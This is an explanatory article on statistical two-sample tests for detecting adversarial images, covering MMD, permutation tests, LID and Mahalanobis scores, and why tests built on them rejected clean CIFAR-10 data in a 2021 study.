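# Why adversarial-example tests built on LID and Mahalanobis features can flag clean data

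## False alarms and what makes a detector a valid test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) gets it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a dog may look the same as before to a person, but the classifier now labels it a truck. Inputs that nobody has attacked are called clean data, or sometimes "natural" or "benign" data. Some defences try to build classifiers that resist these attacks, while others leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect the adversarial examples.

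A detector is no good if it misses attacks or flags clean data. False alarms are easier to overlook because they don't show up in an experiment that tests the detector only on attacks.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

"Slightly" needs a number. Most work on images uses a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which caps how far any colour value of any pixel may move. Within that cap the attacker searches for the version of the image on which the classifier does worst. For an image $x$ with true label $l$, a classifier $f$, and a loss function $\ell$ that is large when $f$ is badly wrong, the attacker wants

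$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f(\tilde{x}), l),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. Each image is made up of 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255, and an attacker can usually raise or lower each value by at most 8. This budget is written as 8/255, or 0.0314 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 with this budget as the most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by how well they withstand attack.

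The fast gradient sign method computes which direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss, then moves them all in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and takes many smaller steps. Attacks with a bigger budget are generally easier to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues that at 8/255, AutoAttack, a popular suite of attacks, perturbs images so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. But neither the attack method nor its budget affects false alarms, because clean data has no perturbation.

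### Two tasks that share the word "detection"

A single-input detector labels one image at a time as clean or adversarial, while a two-sample test decides whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. To detect adversarial data, the test compares a reference set, which the defender trusts to be clean, with a query batch of incoming images.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried to detect adversarial examples both in batches and individually. For most of their datasets and models, a batch of 50 adversarial examples was enough for their two-sample test to reject the null hypothesis in all 200 repetitions. But the test could not identify which inputs the attacker had altered, which they regarded as its main limitation. To label individual inputs, they instead retrained the classifier with an extra output class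 for adversarial examples.

A verdict on the whole batch is still useful in some situations. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe the test as a monitor that runs over a queue of recent queries. When it flags a window, the operator can slow down the sender, switch on a more resource-intensive defence or have a person review the queries. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a company that hires annotators to supply training data and suspects that a competitor has bribed some of them to include adversarial images.

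A false-alarm rate means something different for a single-input detector than for a two-sample test, so a rate for one doesn't carry over to the other. A single-input detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 25 images in a clean batch of 500. A two-sample test with the same rate judges each batch as a whole and will flag about one clean batch in twenty. Suppose we use the single-input detector to test batches, raising an alarm whenever it flags any image. If its errors are independent, the probability of no alarm on a clean batch of 50 images is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, so about 92% of such batches will raise a false alarm.

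### Null hypothesis, type I error, level and power

A statistical test starts from a claim and looks for evidence against it. The claim is the null hypothesis. Here it is that the query batch has the same distribution as the reference set; with $P$ for the reference distribution and $Q$ for the query distribution, $H_0\colon P = Q$. The test then either rejects the null hypothesis or fails to reject it. (As Zhou and colleagues point out, rejection means only that the distributions differ. An attacker is one possible reason. A new camera might be another.)

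The type I error is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. For a detector, this is the false-alarm rate on clean data. The level, written $\alpha$ and usually set to 0.05, is the highest type I error the user will accept. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, describe it as a design parameter that one must choose in advance and that determines the threshold for rejecting. A test is valid if its type I error is no higher than its level. The formal definition in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) requires this bound to hold for every distribution that the two sets might share. A test with a type I error of 5% on photographs of animals but 30% on photographs of road signs would therefore not have level 5%.

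Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, which here means that the query batch contains adversarial examples. It depends on the attack, the perturbation budget, the batch size and the share of the batch that is adversarial. For example, Zhou and colleagues ran SAMMD, the test that Gao and colleagues proposed, against PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255. Its power was 0.29 on batches of 10 images and 0.83 on batches of 50.

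Gretton and colleagues show that at a fixed sample size no test can guarantee high power against every possible difference between two distributions, because some differences are too subtle to show up in that many draws. A limit on the type I error (false-alarm) rate, however, is easy to guarantee. A false-alarm rate well above its stated level is therefore more surprising than a missed attack.

Tests often report a p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The test rejects when the p-value is at or below $\alpha$. For this to give a valid test, the p-value must itself be valid, which *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) defines as

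$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in [0,1], \text{ when } H_0 \text{ is true.}$$

It's easy to get the wrong picture of what p-values do on clean data. Grosse and colleagues wrote that for legitimate data the p-value "should always be very high", and that isn't right. Under a true null hypothesis a well-calibrated p-value is spread about evenly between 0 and 1, so roughly one clean batch in twenty lands below 0.05. Their own results fit this better than their description does: at every sample size, the test accepted clean batches about 95% of the time. (With 200 repetitions the standard error on that figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so it would have exposed a type I error of 15% without difficulty, and one of 6% not at all.)

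A failure to reject also does not show that a batch is clean. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner ran a two-sample test of this family on adversarial images, and it mostly failed to reject. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result. They attributed it largely to the test's low power, which they then tried to increase.

High power alone doesn't make a detector useful. A detector that rejects every batch has a power of 1 against every attack, at every budget and batch size, but it also rejects every clean batch, so its type I error is 1. Gao and colleagues give "rejecting all upcoming data" as their example of an invalid test. A detector that never rejects is valid but has no power. One that ignores the images and rejects at random 5% of the time is valid at the 5% level and has a power of 5%, so a useful detector at that level needs power above 5%.

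Real failures are less obvious. Suppose a test with a stated level of 5% rejects 95% of adversarial batches and 40% of clean ones. Some of those adversarial batches would have been rejected even without an attack, so the 95% can't be compared with the power of a test that keeps its type I error to 5%. The type I error therefore has to be checked before the power means much.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

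To compare two sets of images, a test needs a statistic, a number computed from both sets that tends to be large when their distributions differ. The relevant statistic here is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues set out in full. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages on the two sets, over a chosen family of smooth functions. This difference is large when some function in the family takes high values on one set and low values on the other.

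That sounds like a laborious search, but for a suitable family the answer has a closed form. The family comes from a kernel $k(a,b)$, which one can think of as a similarity score for two inputs. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$: it equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the bandwidth $\sigma$ controls. Then

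$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. In words: take the average similarity within the reference distribution, add the average similarity within the query distribution, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

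For example, suppose each input is either "cat" or "dog", and the kernel is 1 when two inputs match and 0 otherwise. Let $P$ be half cats and half dogs, and let $Q$ be 70% cats. Two draws from $P$ match with probability 0.50, two draws from $Q$ with probability $0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$, and one draw from each with probability $0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50$. So $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.50 + 0.58 - 1.00 = 0.08$.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero if and only if the distributions are identical. This is not true of every kernel. Gretton and colleagues mention that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ only in how heavy their tails are.

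Instead of applying the kernel $k$ to raw pixels, one can run each image through a neural network, keep some numbers that describe the network's internal activations, and compute the MMD on those numbers using the same formula.

In practice $P$ and $Q$ are unknown, so we estimate the expectations by averaging over pairs of images. The estimate is noisy, so even two clean batches will almost never give exactly zero, and the test needs a threshold to separate large values from ordinary ones. No single threshold works for every test, because the size of the MMD depends on the kernel. Gretton and colleagues derive thresholds that hold for any distribution, but this generality makes them high. With 500 images on each side and a kernel that never exceeds 1, one of their formulas puts the 5% threshold for the estimated MMD at about 0.22, while the average value on clean data is at most about 0.063.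 A test with that threshold is valid, but it will miss many attacks.

### How a permutation test sets the threshold

The usual remedy is to let the data supply the threshold. If the null hypothesis is true, then "reference" and "query" are arbitrary labels on images that all came from the same source, and swapping the labels around should make no systematic difference to the statistic. (The technical name for this property is exchangeability: reordering the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged.) A permutation test swaps them many times and looks at what happens. With $n$ reference images and $m$ query images it goes like this:

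1. Compute the statistic, for instance the estimated $\mathrm{MMD}^2$, on the real reference set and the real query batch.
2. Pool all $n+m$ images, shuffle them, and deal them out again into a pretend reference set of size $n$ and a pretend query batch of size $m$.
3. Compute the same statistic on the pretend sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $R$ reshuffled values.
5. Compare the real value with the reshuffled ones through the p-value

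$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reshuffled values} \ge \text{real value}\}}{R + 1},$$

and reject the null hypothesis if $p \le \alpha$.

With 199 reshuffles and a level of 5%, the test rejects when at most nine of the reshuffled values are at least as large as the real one. If the query batch is full of adversarial examples and the statistic responds to them, the real value is unusually large, because the real split puts all the adversarial examples on one side while the reshuffled splits scatter them over both. If the batch is clean, the real split is equivalent to another random reshuffle, so its value is no more likely to be extreme than any of the others.

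The 1 in the numerator and in the denominator counts the real ordering as one of the possible orderings. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains how including that ordering makes the test exact for certain levels. Without the 1s, a test at the 5% level with only 20 reshuffles rejects whenever at most one reshuffled value reaches the real one. On clean data without ties, that happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the stated level. The difference becomes small with hundreds of reshuffles.

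*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) allows the statistic to be any function of the data, provided that it is fixed before looking at them. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) notes that permutation turns any statistic into a test that controls type I error. A badly chosen statistic therefore reduces the test's power but should not make it invalid.

In 2021, Gao and colleagues reported two tests that apply the MMD to features used by well-known single-input detectors. One used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is estimated from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours. The other used the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the nearest class average. Both tests rejected clean data much more often than their stated rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues attributed this to the features being "sensitive to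 any perturbation", which they said made the tests mistake clean images for adversarial ones. But neither the clean images nor the reference set had been perturbed, so it is unclear whether sensitivity could have raised the type I error, or what else might have.

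## How LID and Mahalanobis scores are computed and what changes them

A neural network classifier processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer outputs a probability for each class. An attack that changes the final answer must also change the activations, even if it barely changes the pixels. LID and the Mahalanobis score measure how unusual an image's activations look. Both began in 2018 as parts of single-input detectors, and researchers still use them as baselines. For example, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its own detector with both.

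### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The "dimensionality" in LID describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If data points lie evenly along a line and you look twice as far from one of them, you find twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet you find four times as many, and in a solid block eight times as many. In $m$ dimensions the count grows like $r^m$, where $r$ is the distance, so you can work out $m$ from the growth rate.

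Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, apply this idea to the surroundings of a single point $x$. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The local intrinsic dimensionality at that distance is

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and the LID of $x$ is the limit as $r$ shrinks to zero. If $F(r) = c\,r^m$, the formula gives exactly $m$. Real data is messier, and the answer is usually not a whole number.

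Nobody knows $F$ in practice, so Ma and colleagues estimate the LID from the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ between $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The LID formula uses logarithms because, if the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows like $r^m$, the average of $-\log(r_i/r_k)$ is roughly $1/m$, so its reciprocal is roughly $m$.

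If three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, dividing by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1, whose natural logarithms are $-1.386$, $-0.693$ and 0. Their average is $-0.693$, so the LID estimate is $1/0.693 = 1.44$. If the distances are instead 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms are $-0.693$, $-0.288$ and 0, the average is $-0.327$, and the estimate is 3.06. The estimate rises because the two smaller distances are now closer to the largest, which hasn't changed.

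LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so distances of 10, 20 and 40 also give 1.44. A high LID means that a point's neighbours are all at about the same distance from it, not that they are far away. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two points that each have 50 neighbours, at the same average distance and with the same estimated density around them, but have LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

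Ma and colleagues explain why an attack would raise the LID by starting from the common assumption that clean images lie on or near thin surfaces within the space of all possible images. An attacker can alter every pixel, so the altered image is likely to end up slightly off its original surface, with neighbours that belong to several different surfaces. Leaving the surface can raise the estimate by itself. Suppose a point lies on a flat sheet with its neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 4 from them, and then moves straight off the sheet by 2. By Pythagoras the distances become 2.24, 2.83 and 4.47, and the estimate rises from 1.44 to 2.61. If the point moves off by only 0.1, the estimate rises from 1.443 to 1.447. The LID therefore rises noticeably only when the displacement is large enough compared with the distances to the neighbours.

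(Anyone comparing the original papers will notice that the 2018 Mahalanobis paper prints the LID formula without the final inversion, which would turn 1.44 into 0.69. Its experiments used the code from Ma and colleagues, so this is probably a misprint.)

### From LID estimates to a detector

Ma and colleagues compute the LID on activations, separately at every layer. They train their detector as follows:

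1. Take a minibatch (a small random group) of 100 clean images.
2. Make an adversarial copy of each image, and a noisy copy to which random noise has added a change of the same size as the attack's.
3. Run all 300 images through the classifier and record the activations at each layer.
4. At each layer, find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image among the 100 clean ones, and estimate its LID from those distances.
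5. Train a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the LID estimates and converts it to a probability, to give high values to the adversarial copies and low values to the clean and noisy images.

For CIFAR-10, their network had 26 layers by this count, so each image became a list of 26 numbers. They used 20 neighbours for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 30 for SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The neighbours of a new image come from a minibatch of clean training images.

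With so few neighbours, the estimate is noisy. Even if the neighbours followed the $r^m$ pattern perfectly, an estimate from 20 of them would have a standard deviation of about $m/\sqrt{20}$, or 22% of the true value. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on samples this small, but argue that the training step more than compensates for this instability. Detection improved when they raised the minibatch size to 1,000.

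The procedure also treats clean images slightly differently from adversarial and noisy copies. A copy can have its own original among the 100 clean images, whereas a clean image doesn't count as its own neighbour. One very close neighbour lowers the LID estimate. For example, changing the distances from 1, 2 and 4 to 0.1, 2 and 4 lowers it from 1.44 to 0.68, though the effect is much weaker with 20 neighbours. In practice, a defender usually won't have the original of an adversarial image, so LID scores may differ a little from those in the experiment.

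### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compare an image with the classes that the network already knows. Write $f(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at the penultimate layer, just before the network computes its class probabilities. From the $N$ labelled training images, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$, they compute an average for each class and one covariance matrix for all the classes together:

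$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of image $x_i$. The covariance matrix records how much the activations vary around their class averages, and which of them vary together. The score for a new image is then

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

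This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, so higher scores mean more normal images. It's easier to think about the squared distance itself, where larger means more unusual. The new image needs no label, since the formula uses whichever class is nearest.

The Mahalanobis score is based on a model in which each class's activations form a Gaussian (bell-curve) cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. Lee and colleagues motivate this model by showing that it leads to class probabilities of the same form as those an ordinary classifier computes. They also checked it by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average activations, which was about as accurate as using the network's own answer.

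The Mahalanobis distance differs from an ordinary distance because it uses the inverse covariance $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$. Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently with variances 1 and 0.01. If an image starts at its class average, shifting the first activation by 0.3 adds $0.3^2/1 = 0.09$ to the squared distance. Shifting the second by 0.3 adds $0.3^2/0.01 = 9$, a hundred times as much, because the shift is only 0.3 standard deviations for the first activation but three for the second.

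Most clean images aren't exactly at their class average, so a perturbation doesn't always raise the score. An image 0.1 above the average in the second direction has a squared distance of 1. An upward shift of 0.3 takes it to 0.4 above, and its squared distance rises to 16. If the image had started 0.1 below the average, the same shift would have raised its squared distance only to 4. An image that started 0.3 below would land on the average and look normal, with its squared distance falling from 9 to 0. Across images placed evenly above and below the average, the shift still adds a mean of 9 to the squared distance.

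Whether an addition of 9 is noticeable depends on the number of activations and the number of images. With 512 activations, as in some of the experiments by Lee and colleagues, an ideal Gaussian model gives clean images an average squared distance of 512 from their own class average, with a standard deviation of 32. An extra 9 would not be noticeable in a single image. But the average over a batch of 500 images has a standard deviation of only about 1.4, so the same shift would be easy to detect. A two-sample test can therefore detect shifts in a feature that are much too small for a single-input detector.

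The nearest-class rule can also miss some attacks. If an attack moves the final activations of a dog picture into the middle of the "truck" cloud, their distance to the nearest class average is small, and they look like those of a normal truck. This is one reason to look at earlier layers as well.

### Input pre-processing and layer weights

Lee and colleagues add two steps to the basic score. The first changes the image before scoring it:

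$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big).$$

Pre-processing moves every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction makes the image look more normal. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method but raises the Mahalanobis score instead of the classifier's loss. This nudge is meant to affect normal images differently from abnormal ones, and it seems to work. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier to pick out house-number images, which don't belong to any of its classes, while accepting 95% of the images that do. They detected 54.5% of the house numbers with the basic score and 92.3% after adding pre-processing.

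The full Mahalanobis method includes a pre-processing step that perturbs every image, including clean ones. This step applies the same rule to every image, so it doesn't explain why one clean batch would look different from another.

The second addition is to compute the score at several layers, each with its own class averages and covariance. If a layer's activations form a grid across the image, Lee and colleagues first average over the grid to get one number per channel. They then combine the layers as a weighted sum, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$, where $M_\ell$ is the score at layer $\ell$ and $\alpha_\ell$ its weight. They fit the weights by logistic regression, much as in the LID detector, so that a layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero. To train the regression to detect adversarial examples, they used a random 10% of the test images, along with noisy and adversarial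 versions, and kept the rest for evaluation.

### Where other data enters the scores

Neither score depends on the new image alone. The table lists what else goes into each, and which images supply it.

| Ingredient | Method | Images that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the classifier | Both | Labelled training images |
| Pool of possible neighbours | LID | A minibatch of clean images |
| Number of neighbours $k$ | LID | Clean, noisy and adversarial images |
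| Class averages and covariance at each layer | Mahalanobis | Labelled training images |
| Size $\varepsilon$ of the pre-processing step | Mahalanobis | Clean, noisy and adversarial images |
| Weights of the layers | Both | Clean, noisy and adversarial images |

Once all the parameters are fitted, an image's Mahalanobis score stays the same. Its LID score can still change with the minibatch, because a new minibatch supplies different neighbours for the estimate. Images in the same minibatch also share possible neighbours, so an unusual minibatch of 100 images can shift many of their scores at once.

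This matters for two-sample tests because the reference images are clean, which makes them a natural source for the class averages or the neighbours. If the query images aren't used in the same way, the two groups may get different scores even when all the images are clean.

The layer weights matter less for the two tests by Gao and colleagues, who describe their kernel's inputs as LID features and Mahalanobis features. A test can compare the lists of layer scores directly, without a logistic regression to combine them.

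### How LID responds to noise

Gao and colleagues attribute the high type I errors to features that are "sensitive to any perturbation", but they report no measurement of this sensitivity in the body of their paper. The original LID experiments suggest that LID features do not have this sensitivity.

Ma and colleagues plotted the last-layer LID scores of 100 CIFAR-10 images and of noisy and adversarial copies of them. They made the adversarial copies with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a very small change that still fools the classifier. The adversarial copies had clearly higher scores than the clean and noisy images. The noise was as large as the attack's perturbation, but the noisy copies scored so close to the clean images that their lines in the plot lie on top of each other. Ma and colleagues found the same on SVHN.

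These are the raw scores, before any logistic regression, so the result can't be due to step 5 of the training procedure, which trains the detector to treat noisy images as normal. The direction of the change seems to be what matters. An attacker picks the one direction, out of thousands, that has the most effect on the network's output, and random noise is very unlikely to match that direction.

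The noise in this experiment was faint, however. The attack's average perturbation on CIFAR-10 had a length of 0.37 (the square root of the summed squares, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Spread over 3,072 values, that is a typical change of 1.7 on the scale from 0 to 255, too small to see. For SVHN the typical change is 2.7. Heavier noise might well have an effect. The best evidence on this comes from MNIST, where the attack needed a much larger perturbation, equivalent to about 38 per pixel on the same scale. Even there, Ma and colleagues found that adversarial images had significantly higher LID scores than noisy ones. They tested only random noise, not blur or compression.

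How well LID detects adversarial images also depends on the layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, LID began to separate them from other images only in the fully connected layers near the end. In the earlier convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges and make up most of the network, it was little better than guessing, even though the attack fooled the classifier almost every time.

Other attacks have less effect on LID than the one in the plots. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) found that LID detectors tend to miss more adversarial examples as the attacker makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answer. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) altered images to distort the classifier's confidence without changing its answer. Both LID and Mahalanobis detectors generally detected these attacks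 less reliably than ordinary ones, and LID was close to guessing in some cases.

### How the Mahalanobis score responds to noise, blur and compression

The claim fits the Mahalanobis score better. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) measured how well the score separates clean images from corrupted versions of the same images. They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who devised the score. They used 19 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 and 12 on a set of traffic signs, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy for some of these corruptions. Guessing would be right about half the time.

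| Images | Corruption | Mildest level | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 90.9% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 87.8% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG compression | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Traffic signs | Noise | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Traffic signs | Gaussian blur | 61.7% | 92.3% |
| Traffic signs | Codec errors | 56.2% | 56.1% |

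On CIFAR-10, the score detects all four corruptions, even when they are mild. Brightness changes are no easier to detect at the most severe level than at the mildest, which would be surprising if the score simply tracked the size of the change. The score responds much more weakly to corruptions of traffic signs. It barely distinguishes mild noise from no noise, and codec errors, which arise when software encodes or decodes video, remain hard to detect at every level.

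The codec errors are the clearest counterexample to "any perturbation". Lee, Lehman and colleagues ran a second detector on the same images, using features based on how much the network would have to change to represent each image better. It reached 72.1% at the mildest level and 84.3% at the most severe. So the corruption was detectable from the network, but the Mahalanobis score missed most of it.

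Lee, Lehman and colleagues trained each detector to tell clean images from corrupted ones, so these percentages are accuracies on that task, not false-alarm rates. A high accuracy shows that the scores contain information about the corruption, but a detector trained to detect attacks might use that information differently or give it no weight.

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes an attempt to use Mahalanobis distance to find AI-generated faces that an attacker had perturbed to get past deepfake detectors. Real photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 70 or 80 nearly always lay further from the average for real faces than the adversarial images did. A rule that flags distant images would therefore have flagged these clean photographs first. The setting partly explains this, since an attack that makes fakes pass as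 real presumably tends to move them towards the real faces.

The suggested remedy was to combine several layers. The reasoning was that JPEG compression mostly disturbs the early layers, which respond to fine detail, while an attack should show up mainly in the later ones. If that's right, the effect of compression on the score depends heavily on which layers the score uses and how it weights them.

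The fitted parts of the method also affect how well it detects attacks. Lee, Lehman and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10 with and without input pre-processing and the combination of layers. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial example scores as more unusual than a random clean image, so guessing gives 0.5. With one of their two networks, the basic score had an AUROC of 0.82 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.56 against PGD. Adding both steps, with the best settings for each attack, raised these to more than 0.99 and 0.76. When they tuned the detector on a different attack, its AUROC against PGD fell to 0.61.

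## The 2021 experiment in which clean data was rejected

Gao and colleagues built their tests on LID and Mahalanobis features as baselines for a paper on whether the MMD can detect adversarial examples. Two groups had tested this in 2017 and reached opposite conclusions.

### The 2017 disagreement over the MMD

Grosse and colleagues ran their test on MNIST digits, on Android apps with 955 yes-or-no properties each, and on blood-serum measurements from people with and without breast cancer. They applied a Gaussian kernel directly to these raw inputs, without a neural network. Their main attack on MNIST was the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.275, which allows each pixel to change by up to 70 on a scale from 0 to 255. The test detected this attack easily but had much more trouble with subtle ones. One subtle attack fooled a decision tree (a classifier that asks a series of simple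 questions) by changing about one pixel per image, and the test couldn't detect it reliably even with 500 images.

Before running the test, the researchers measured the MMD between MNIST training images and several other sets, averaging over sets of 1,000 images. Some of the other sets contained images changed by attacks, and others contained images changed by ordinary image operations.

| Images compared with the training images | MMD |
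|---|---|
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel changed | 0.100 |
| Unaltered test images | 0.105 |
| Saliency-map attack, about 20 pixels changed | 0.140 |
| Fast gradient sign method, budget 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Mirror images | 0.306 |
| Fast gradient sign method, budget 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 |

Mirroring the digits raised the MMD about as much as the weaker gradient attack did, and subsampling them raised it far more than the stronger attack did. The figure for blur is less certain because, according to the accompanying text, blur noticeably affected only a different measure, the energy distance. The MMD is therefore very sensitive to changes that involve no attacker. Yet the test built on it had the correct false-alarm rate here, rejecting only about 5% of clean batches.

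Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods, including this one. They first drew two random sets of clean test images and confirmed that the test did not reject. They then filled one of the sets with adversarial examples from their own attack, aimed at a particular wrong class. The test still did not reject with 100 images or, on CIFAR-10, with all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification".

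The two groups used very different attacks, which explains some of the disagreement. Against an undefended MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner changed images by an average distance of 2.05, or typically 19 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.169, or typically 0.8 per pixel.

A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels would struggle to detect such a small attack. Suppose two unrelated photographs differ by about 50, on a scale of 0 to 255, in each of their 3,072 colour values. When the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between the photographs is 10.9. If an attack moves one of them by 0.169 at right angles to the line between them, the distance grows by only about 0.001, by Pythagoras' theorem. The Gaussian kernel depends only on distance, so the similarity score hardly changes.

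The CIFAR-10 experiment itself may also have been flawed. Carlini and Wagner don't specify where the 10,000 clean images came from. If they were the originals of the 10,000 adversarial ones, the two sets would be nearly identical and the MMD between them would be close to zero. Almost any reshuffle would put both versions of some photographs in the same set, making the two sets less alike and the MMD larger. The p-value would then be close to 1, however many images were used. Grosse and colleagues allowed for this when they measured the MMD by drawing their images at random from 60,000, so that an original and its altered copy would rarely appear together.

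### Why Gao and colleagues thought the test had failed

In the first version of the reply, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Gao and colleagues conclude that clean and adversarial data come from different distributions. They argue that earlier uses of the MMD missed the difference for three reasons: the Gaussian kernel was too simple, nobody had tuned the test for power, and the test didn't account for possible dependence among adversarial images. SAMMD has a component to address each problem.

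The new kernel combines two similarity scores:

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\lambda)\,s(x,y) + \lambda\big]\,q(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's penultimate-layer activations, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. An adversarial image of a dog may have almost the same pixels as the original but very different activations. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and two images have $q = 0.8$. If their activations are similar, with $s = 0.9$, the combined score is $0.91 \times 0.8 = 0.73$. If their activations are far apart, with $s = 0.1$, it falls to $0.19 \times 0.8 = 0.15$. Because $\lambda$ is above 0, the pixels always keep some weight, whatever the activations are, which ensures that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

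Carlini and Wagner had earlier tested a detector that scores a single image by how close its final hidden-layer activations are to those of training images from the same class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example looked more normal than the original 80% of the time, which defeats a detector that flags abnormal images. A two-sample test need not have this problem, because it can reject a batch for looking too typical just as well as for looking strange.

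To deal with the second problem, Gao and colleagues chose the kernel's parameters to maximise power. For $n$ images on each side, the power of an MMD test is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is roughly the standard deviation of the estimated $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ when the distributions differ, and $r/n$ is the threshold for rejecting. The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, so the thing to maximise is the ratio $\mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma$.

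A kernel with a smaller MMD can give a more powerful test. Suppose one kernel gives $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.02$ with $\sigma = 0.4$, and another gives 0.01 with $\sigma = 0.1$. If we ignore the second term, a test with 500 images in each sample has a power of about 87% with the first kernel and about 99% with the second.

This tuning could easily have inflated the type I error rate, because a kernel chosen to separate two particular sets of images will exaggerate any chance differences between them. Gao and colleagues took the standard precaution of tuning the kernel on one pair of sets, then keeping it fixed when testing on others.

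### Dependent images and the wild bootstrap

The third reason is that the queries may not be independent. If an attacker sends 20 adversarial versions of the same photograph, the query batch holds much less information than its size suggests. An ordinary permutation test is then no longer appropriate, because reshuffling splits up these related images.

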